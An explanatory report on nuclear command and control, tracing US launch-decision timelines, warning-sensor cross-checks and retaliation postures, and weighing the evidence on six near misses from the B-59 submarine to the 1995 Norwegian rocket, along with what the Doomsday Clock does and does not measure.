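# AI in nuclear command and control: near misses, the Doomsday Clock and the evidence on nuclear risk

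## How is a nuclear launch decided, and how much time is there?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order to its forces. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each needs such a system. The American and Russian systems are the largest and date from the Cold War. The United States is now replacing much of its system, which has started a debate over how much of the work artificial intelligence should do. People in this debate often appeal to past false alarms and to the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Whether those appeals are sound depends partly on how a launch decision is made and how many minutes it allows.

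Automation means using a machine to do a task that a person did before, by either fixed or learned rules. AI here means only software that learns from data, including large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Nuclear warning has used automation since the 1950s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it to SAGE, one of the first computer networks, which connected early warning with the centres that controlled fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviet computer that raised a false alarm in 1983 also worked by fixed rules, so neither system was AI in this sense.

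### The parts of the system

The American nuclear command and control system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the armed services and commands. It grew piecemeal over decades, and the Congressional Budget Office expects its upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

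The process starts with early warning, which means detecting missile launches and judging whether they are an attack. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom pick up the missile later in its flight, and other sensors in space detect nuclear explosions. The data go to crews at several centres, mainly NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that validates warnings of an attack on North America; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. If the crews take a warning seriously, officers hold a conference call over dedicated links, which can escalate step by step to the president.

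Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A military aide stays nearby with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president carries a card with personal identity codes. After the president chooses a plan and proves their identity, the Pentagon centre turns the choice into a short coded order, an Emergency Action Message, and sends it to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Airborne command posts can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

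All of this has to satisfy what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. A presidential order must always get through, even during a nuclear attack, and a weapon must never go off without one. The two demands conflict because every extra check on an order can also delay or block a genuine one.

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes different arrangements in India, Pakistan and China. India and Pakistan each have a collective body chaired by the prime minister, with command hubs close to the political centres. China's system is simpler and has little old hardware to refit.

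### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timetable of an American response to a Russian missile attack on the continental United States. Bruce Blair was a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, and the National Security Archive (2019) called him the "most persistent and well-informed critic" of the posture he describes. Some steps in the timetable overlap.

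| Minutes after Russian launch | Length of step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 minute | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plumes and send the data to the warning centres |
| 1 to 4 | 3 minutes | Warning crews report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | 5 minutes | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and gather whichever advisers they can reach |
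| 9 to 10 | 1 minute | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences |
| 10 to 15 | 5 minutes | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | 7 minutes | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | 30 seconds | The president states a choice and the Pentagon checks the identity codes |
| 18 to 20 | 2 minutes | The Pentagon formats and transmits the order |
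| 20 to 22 | 2 minutes | Crews authenticate the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | 5 minutes | Missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | 3 minutes | The first Russian warheads detonate |

These durations are an outside estimate, and official sources give much less detail. The Congressional Research Service gives flight times of about 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russian territory and about half that for one fired from a submarine closer to the American coast. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is the most authoritative unclassified study of how long the steps in between take. Congress required the study, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. It puts the window in a mass attack at "a limited number of minutes" and leaves operational details to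 a classified annex.

Decision time is the time a leader has left after detection, assessment and briefing, before it is too late for the forces to carry out an order. Blair estimates seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. All of them start from the same half-hour of flight but differ on how much of it the other steps take. No public source settles which is right, so a claim that a new tool would give a president three more minutes, or three fewer, has to be weighed against a baseline that is uncertain by more than that.

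Missiles launched from submarines leave less time. On Blair's schedule, one that landed after fifteen minutes would arrive while the president was still deliberating. Crews would presumably shorten the earlier steps, but the whole sequence would still have to fit into the shorter flight. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no time for a decision.

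Better sensors could not add much time. Satellites already detect a launch within about a minute, and Chambers and colleagues concluded that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the attacking missiles' flight time sets the limit.

The deadline exists mainly because missiles in silos cannot move and an attacker can aim at them, and because of the fear that an attack might kill the president or cut the links to the forces before any order had gone out. Submarines and bombers do not have to be used before the attack arrives, since submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off and wait. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed, and bombers follow hours later.

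Chambers and colleagues object to step-by-step sequences like this because they make a launch look like the natural end of the process. They argue that in practice officials would move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, and that a president could always decline to act and wait for more information. They also think an American president is more likely to face a nuclear decision after an adversary has used a few weapons in a regional war, with hours or days to respond. Their objection is fair for most crises, but it applies less to a false alarm of a mass attack, because the short times in the table would then apply.

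The short time available also affects whose advice the president hears. Blair reports that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their view. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to take part had minimal exposure to the procedure. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

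### Why warning crews compare satellites with radar

American crews look for confirmation from "two independent information sources using different physical principles" before they assess an attack on the United States as a viable threat. The military calls this rule dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars send out radio waves and measure what bounces back. Sunlight glinting off cloud may resemble a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo, and an object that confuses a radar is unlikely to give off the heat of a missile engine at the right place and time.

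To illustrate how much comparing satellite and radar data can reduce false alarms, suppose each system gave a false picture of an attack in one hour out of every thousand. If the errors were unrelated, both would occur in the same hour about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years. This figure depends on the errors being unrelated. A fault in a computer that handles both streams of data could imitate an attack on both at once, and the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did arise in the computers that processed or displayed warnings.

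Confirmation also takes time. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon, so in Blair's timetable the radar data arrive between minutes 10 and 15. By then the head of Strategic Command has briefed the president. The best check against a false alarm therefore comes while the president is deliberating, and a president who decided quickly could do so before it was complete.

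People also set how readily the system reports a threat. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 Strategic Command manual released under the US Freedom of Information Act. According to the manual, operators can adjust the balance between catching real events and issuing mistaken reports, but the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed when warning of short-range missiles in a war zone, but the manual requires warning of an attack on the United States to be unambiguous as well as timely.

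Human analysts then weigh the result against the international situation, reasoning that a mass attack is improbable without a preceding crisis. This safeguard weakens as relations deteriorate. In a conventional war, an enemy might also have already damaged the satellites and radars, so crews would have poorer data when an attack was most believable.

### When to retaliate

States can plan to answer an attack at different moments:

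- **Launch on warning** means firing on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed.
- **Launch under attack**, in the sense used here, means firing after the first detonations while the rest of the attack is still arriving.
- **Retaliation after absorbing a strike**, or "riding out" the attack, means firing afterwards with whatever forces survive.

The choice among them largely determines how dangerous a false alarm is. If satellites and radars both falsely detect several hundred missiles, a leader following launch on warning already has all the evidence the plan requires, and no one can reverse the decision once missiles have left, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) stresses. A leader who waits for detonations will discover the error within about half an hour, when none occur, without having fired a missile. That leader may still put forces on higher alert in the meantime,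 which is dangerous if the adversary notices and does the same.

American officials often use "launch under attack" to mean firing before impact. Lewis defines the US policy of that name as the option to fire silo missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they destroy their targets, which is launch on warning as defined above. Russian military specialists commonly take the phrase to mean a strike after confirmed explosions. An American and a Russian can therefore agree that both countries plan for launch under attack but mean different things. Chambers and colleagues found the vocabulary so confusing that they used "employ before destruction" instead.

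Launch on warning became possible once sensors could detect an incoming attack. According to the National Security Archive, Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, observed in 1959 that early detection would let the United States fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them, and the first warning radars, completed soon afterwards, gave about fifteen minutes' notice. The United States has kept the option ever since, but successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that the Biden administration confirmed this policy in 2022, but also describes the American posture as launch on warning. The two descriptions are compatible because the missiles and procedures are ready for a launch within minutes, but the plans do not require one.

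The United States does not need to rely on it because US forces, above all submarines, could retaliate after a nuclear attack. This second-strike capability matters for crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears losing its forces if it waits. Vulnerable missiles weaken that stability, and so does a fragile command system, because a president who expected to lose contact with the forces might feel pressed to order a launch while the order could still get through.

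Chambers and colleagues recommended keeping the prompt launch option for deterrence, because an attacker who cannot be sure of destroying the silo missiles on the ground has less reason to attempt a surprise strike. Opponents answer that the time pressure risks a catastrophic mistake to protect weapons that the United States could do without. Chambers and colleagues judged that Russia could almost certainly not destroy a large part of the American force without getting dramatically better at finding submarines. They argue that this makes a panicked launch less likely, but it also makes the prompt option less necessary. They rated the probability of a mass launch when there is no real threat as "extremely low". This is an expert judgement based on 33 interviews, a workshop and two exercises, and they acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective.

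Part of the public dispute is about readiness rather than policy, with critics describing missiles as on "hair trigger" alert. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* quotes Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, dismissing the phrase as "not a thing" because the missiles are not launched without a presidential order. This addresses the worry about accidental launch, but not the worry that a president might give a valid order based on a false report. Under one proposed remedy, "decide under attack", the president would choose a response immediately but delay its execution until a set time. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

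### Russian and Chinese posture

The Soviet Union also built warning radars and satellites, but its main option was to retaliate after absorbing an attack, according to Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Western writers have often assumed instead that it planned to fire on the evidence of these warning systems. In Khromov's account, the Soviet Union could fire while warheads were still arriving only from the 1980s, after an expensive effort to harden missiles against nearby explosions. Even then, the order could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A warning could trigger a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible and authorised the military to carry one out if further conditions were met, including detonations. One reason for this caution was geography, which meant the warning system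 could not give Soviet leaders enough time to decide before the first warheads landed.

The Carnegie Endowment (2015) presents the contrary view that both Russia and the United States continue to plan for launch on warning in response to a massive attack. Khromov's testimony is detailed and comes from inside the Soviet weapons programme, but it describes the Soviet period. President Putin has since spoken publicly of a scenario that sounds like launch on warning, and outsiders do not know whether Russian procedures have changed to match. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, describes Russia's nuclear doctrine as lowering the threshold for nuclear use, but a state can widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons without shortening the time it waits after an alarm.

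China appears to be moving towards prompt launch. In its annual report on the Chinese military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, the Pentagon assesses that China "probably made progress" in 2024 on an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch before an enemy's first strike can detonate. The Heritage Foundation lists further findings that China has more than 100 silos likely to hold missiles and very likely meant for this purpose, and that its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. These are American intelligence judgements about a posture still under construction. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, considers it unlikely that China would make retaliation automatic under this system. But it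 worries that Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, could undermine the separate comparison of satellite and radar data.

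## What happened in the best-known near misses?

A near miss is an event said to have brought the use of nuclear weapons closer without causing it, though how much closer is often disputed. Six cases recur in arguments about nuclear weapons and AI. In some, sensors or computers falsely reported an attack, and in others, one side misread the other's actions. Much of the commonly repeated detail comes from memoirs and interviews given years later, and documents released since then support some of it and contradict some of it.

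### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning crews often dealt with doubtful signals. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 78 conference calls in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Duty officers handled these calls, known as missile display conferences, among themselves. If they could not rule out a threat, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers and began steps to protect the forces. The next level, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

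Officers called four threat assessment conferences in those eighteen months. The first, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar on the West Coast picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and identified it as a missile fired from a submarine. William Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described the call later that day to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. The radar indicated with high confidence that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, and Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed.

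The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more serious. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation passed into the live warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and people still tell the story that way, but the National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), considers this a distortion.

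NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack warning was false, according to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive. They began alerting forces and checking the warning, as their procedures required, while the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post also took off without the president or the defense secretary on board. Officers dismissed the alarm after finding that satellites and radars showed no launches.

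The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to President Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would need to test software on the live system again.

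The next two alarms came from a hardware fault. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC staff also telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any indication of a launch. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. About twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display also began to show an attack.

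Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The alarm still lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which the senators said was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference itself triggered protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The records do not show why the officers needed a higher-level conference to end the alarm when they already knew the data were false.

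Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so when the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, the messages looked like warnings of an attack. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, attributed the failure to a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings.

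On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although it had learned three days earlier that the display could be wrong. Accounts differ on whether this second alarm led to a threat assessment conference. GAO lists one, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers contained the alarm below that level. Hart and Goldwater's list agrees with the memo.

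Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, retold in his memoirs one of the least certain stories from this period, which he had heard from Brzezinski. As Brzezinski remembered it, Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again, this time to report that no other sensors had detected a launch. The National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests November, but the hour fits the June alarm.

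NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the false data correctly at every step. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officers might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The records support the senators' account of what happened, but they can't show whether Sagan was right, because none of these alarms came during a serious crisis.

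### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse time. Soviet leaders feared that the United States was acquiring the means to destroy their government and missiles in a first strike. On 1 September, Soviet commanders had mistaken a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace for an American spy plane, and a Soviet fighter had shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

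Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel with an engineering background, was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Oko early-warning satellites. Chatham House, a British research institute, has reconstructed the events mainly from Petrov's interviews. Shortly after midnight, the system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites matched.

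Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He looked for confirmation outside the satellite system, but there was no supporting radar data and bad weather prevented a visual check. The high rating made him suspicious, because he did not think it was technically possible in those conditions. He also reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He knew that the satellites had gone into service in a hurry, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Investigators afterwards concluded that reflected sunlight had caused false readings from the satellites' infrared sensors.

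It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have fired its missiles because of a satellite warning, or that Petrov's report would have decided the matter. The claim that he saved the world, which is often made, depends on both assumptions.

Testimony from Gennady Khromov, a Soviet weapons official, indicates that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing. Chatham House also believes that the Soviet posture was to launch under attack rather than on warning, but this is hard to reconcile with its statement that the false alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation".

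Petrov was also far from any decision to retaliate, with at least three command centres above his: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Historians disagree about whether the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically. If it had, the General Staff would have known about the warning whatever Petrov did, and would have wanted his opinion on it. Officers at each level could have rejected the alarm, and the longer they waited, the more reason they would have had to doubt it, because no radar was detecting any missiles.

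If they had all believed it, they would probably have gone no further than issuing the preliminary command, which readied the forces without launching them. That would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed one of the barriers to a launch during a very tense period.

The historian Simon Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away. He argues that officers who expected an American attack would have been slower to dismiss the warning. This is reasonable, but Miles also notes that they had limited confidence in the new satellite system, which could also explain why they dismissed the warning so quickly.

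Petrov's decision was still admirable. The satellite system's designers took pride in having computers, rather than people, assess the warnings, so he had to telephone his superiors and insist that the computer was wrong. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack or said nothing, and he did not know either. He is not known to have claimed that he prevented a nuclear war. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Bruce Blair, who met him, thought it mattered that nobody had trained Petrov to accept a computer's assessment as final.

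The public record of the incident is limited. The Soviet authorities kept it secret, and it became known only in the 1990s, when Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the missile defence forces, described it in his memoirs. One semi-official Russian history dates what seems to be the same alarm to July 1983, possibly by mistake, and mentions a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. There is good evidence that the alarm happened and that Petrov called it false, but his reasoning and much of the minute-by-minute story come from his own recollections.

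### Able Archer 83 and Project RYaN

Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. There is dispute over whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack, but no sensor gave a false alarm.

The main part of the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe and NATO eventually used nuclear weapons to stop them. NATO held the exercise every year, but new features in 1983 included different message formats, long radio silences and a move to an alternate headquarters. Soviet officers knew that an exercise could hide an attack, because the Soviet Union had used one to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

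Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness, and American intelligence released in 2021 indicates that the commander of one Soviet air army ordered his units to prepare for immediate nuclear use. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised his commander not to raise American readiness. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure he would have given the same advice if he had known the full extent of the Soviet alert. The American system for detecting preparations for war had raised no alarm, which Perroots blamed on a failure to pass intercepted communications to the people who most needed them.

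The claim that Soviet leaders feared an imminent attack comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky described an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November in which KGB headquarters reported an alert at American bases and suggested that preparations for a first strike might have begun. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed American records, interviewed officials and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Chatham House goes further, saying the exercise raised tensions so much that either side could easily have been provoked into a nuclear attack.

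Project RYaN, which is central to this account, was an effort by Soviet and allied intelligence services to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. Its name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers proposed to watch for signs such as full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, officials leaving dinners abruptly and museums moving their collections to safety. Computers would then combine the reports and estimate whether an attack was coming. According to the advisory board, anxious leaders demanded more reports, which increased their anxiety.

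Miles challenges this with documents from archives across the former Soviet bloc. He found that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983 and far from ready to guide a decision about war. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and officials argued for years about which signs to include before settling on a final list of 292 in 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" were still to come. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called the project a "burdensome waste of time".

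These documents show that the computer system was not working, but RYaN may still have had an effect. The KGB had already sent some of its foreign offices preliminary instructions and a list of warning signs in February 1983. Gordievsky said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow could therefore have received frightening reports without a computer to analyse them.

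Miles has stronger evidence about the leaders themselves. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise began to practise using nuclear weapons, when a government that feared a hidden attack would have been most worried. East German intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance. Soviet officers also listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed that they would recognise a real order to fire. After the Cold War, many senior Soviet officers and officials denied that they had expected an attack. Miles could find no copy of Gordievsky's telegram in the archives.

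The evidence still has gaps. Some Politburo records and the main Soviet intelligence assessments from that month remain classified. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, and important conversations could have taken place at his bedside without leaving a record. Miles answers that Andropov's security staff recalled no emergency visits, and that most of the people he would have summoned deny that there was a war scare. But retired officers may be reluctant to admit fear, and East German intelligence destroyed many files in 1989 while keeping those that made it look competent. Some officials may not have known the exercise by name. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior officer on the General Staff, could not remember Able Archer, but he considered the larger NATO manoeuvres around it the most dangerous of the period.

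The available evidence does not support the claim that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a pre-emptive strike. The risk lower in the chain of command is less clear. If some air units were preparing for nuclear use, an accident or a matching American alert could have led to a clash that neither government wanted. The archives Miles used contain much more evidence about the leaders than about that danger.

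### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The next case came after the Cold War, when relations between Russia and the United States were fairly good. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets. On the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, it looked like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine.

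On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry had sent Russia a letter giving the rocket's launch site, the areas where its parts would fall and a range of launch dates. The radar crew apparently never received this information. In one account, the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military. In another, the letter was lost in the post.

According to Chatham House, Russian officials considered whether the rocket might be meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. Russia's early-warning satellites were working and watched the missile fields in the continental United States, so they could have shown that no mass launch was under way there. But they could not necessarily have ruled out a single missile fired from a submarine near Norway.

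Chatham House found that it is not at all clear when President Boris Yeltsin became involved. In the best-known account, he received the *Cheget*, the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, within minutes. This would make it the only one of the six cases known to have reached a head of state as a live warning. In another account, officials staged the activation of the briefcase the following day to show that Russia's forces were ready. Few official documents are available, so it is also unclear who decided that the rocket was harmless, or on what evidence.

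The radar in this case correctly detected a rocket, but people misinterpreted what it showed because a letter had not reached them.

### The submarine B-59

The oldest of the six cases took place during the Cuban missile crisis and involved a submarine rather than an early-warning system. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers tracked down the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was hot and low on battery power, and its crew had no contact with Moscow and could not reliably tell whether the explosions were signals or the start of a war.

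Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, gave the best-known account about forty years later. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to get the nuclear torpedo ready. Orlov said Savitsky calmed down after speaking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and then brought the submarine to the surface. Popular versions go further than Orlov did, turning this conversation into a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone refused to fire.

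Other Soviet submariners have doubted Orlov's account. Arkhipov said the danger came slightly later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns near it. He feared that a captain in that position could have believed he was under attack and dived to fight back. In all the accounts, a tired crew cut off from its superiors had a nuclear weapon and good reason to think that fighting had begun, but how close anyone came to firing the torpedo is disputed.

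### Where the errors came from and what resolved them

Machines were the main source of error in two of the six cases, the alarms of June 1980 (counted as one case) and the Soviet alarm of September 1983. People were the main source in three, because they misread the other side or failed to pass on a message. The alarm of November 1979 involved both, since NORAD chose to run tests on a live system and the software then put the test data on the wrong display.

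Checking the sensors resolved the American alarms. Individual officers' judgement mattered most in 1962 and in both of the 1983 cases, although Able Archer may have been much less of a crisis than people once thought. Procedures helped when they required crews to compare sources, but in June 1980 they kept bombers and command aircraft on alert after the officers in charge had stopped believing the warning.

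| Case | Main source of the error | What resolved it | How far up it went | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | People: the crew may have taken signal charges for an attack | Judgement of the officers on board | The submarine's captain | Recollections that conflict |
| American alarm, November 1979 | Both: a test on a live system, and software that displayed it as real | Second source: satellites and radars showed no launches | Threat assessment conference; possibly Brzezinski | Good, but nobody explained the exact failure |
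| American alarms, June 1980 | Machine: a faulty chip, made worse by poor message design | Second source: sensors showed no launches, and the displays disagreed | Threat assessment conference on 3 June; possibly Brzezinski | Good, with some conflicts over timing and level |
| Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | Machine: satellites mistook sunlight for missile launches | One person's doubt, supported by the lack of radar confirmation | The General Staff | Mostly Petrov's interviews |
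| Able Archer 83, November 1983 | People: some Soviet officers may have misread an exercise | Perroots's advice not to respond; the Soviet alert also ended early | At least one Soviet air army commander; probably not the Politburo | Extensive but incomplete, and still disputed |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | People: the launch notice did not reach the radar crew | Unknown | Reportedly President Yeltsin, but perhaps only afterwards | Poor |

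## What do the Doomsday Clock and the count of near misses measure?

The Doomsday Clock shows how dangerous a panel of experts thinks the world has become, and near misses like these six are compatible with both a small and a large chance of nuclear war. People who argue about nuclear risk often quote the Clock or add up such cases to show how likely a war is, but neither gives a probability.

### Who sets the Clock

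In 1945, Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and non-profit organisation. In 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. According to the Bulletin's history of the settings, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, she chose that time because, in her words, "it suited my eye".

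At first the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands, after talking to scientists and other experts. When he died in 1973, a board took over. The Bulletin calls it the Science and Security Board, although its page about the board dates the present form to 2008, when a vote split the old Board of Directors in two. The current board's members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. They set the Clock every year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

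Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board, not a computer, sets the time by judging whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in previous years. She said the Bulletin did not formally consider climate change until 2007. It has since added biological threats, AI and disinformation to a clock that originally covered only nuclear war.

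| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None: the artist liked the look of it |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | A treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Mainly nuclear dangers, with climate change and misuse of information technology |
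| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | More aggressive major powers and weakening international cooperation |

The Doomsday Clock was set to two minutes to midnight in both 1953 and 2018. One editor chose the 1953 setting because of the hydrogen bomb. In 2018 a board made the decision after weighing several dangers, although the Bulletin's *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) gave most prominence to nuclear weapons. The two decisions were not made on a common scale, so the matching settings do not show that nuclear war was equally likely in both years.

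### What the 2026 setting includes about AI

The board moved the Clock to 85 seconds on 27 January 2026, closer to midnight than ever before. It was still there in November, and Talker News (2026) expects the next announcement in January 2027. The board's statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), lists many reasons for the change, including the war in Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan, and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Some reasons had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, such as rising temperatures and the risk that scientists might create "mirror" bacteria, which could evade natural controls on their growth.

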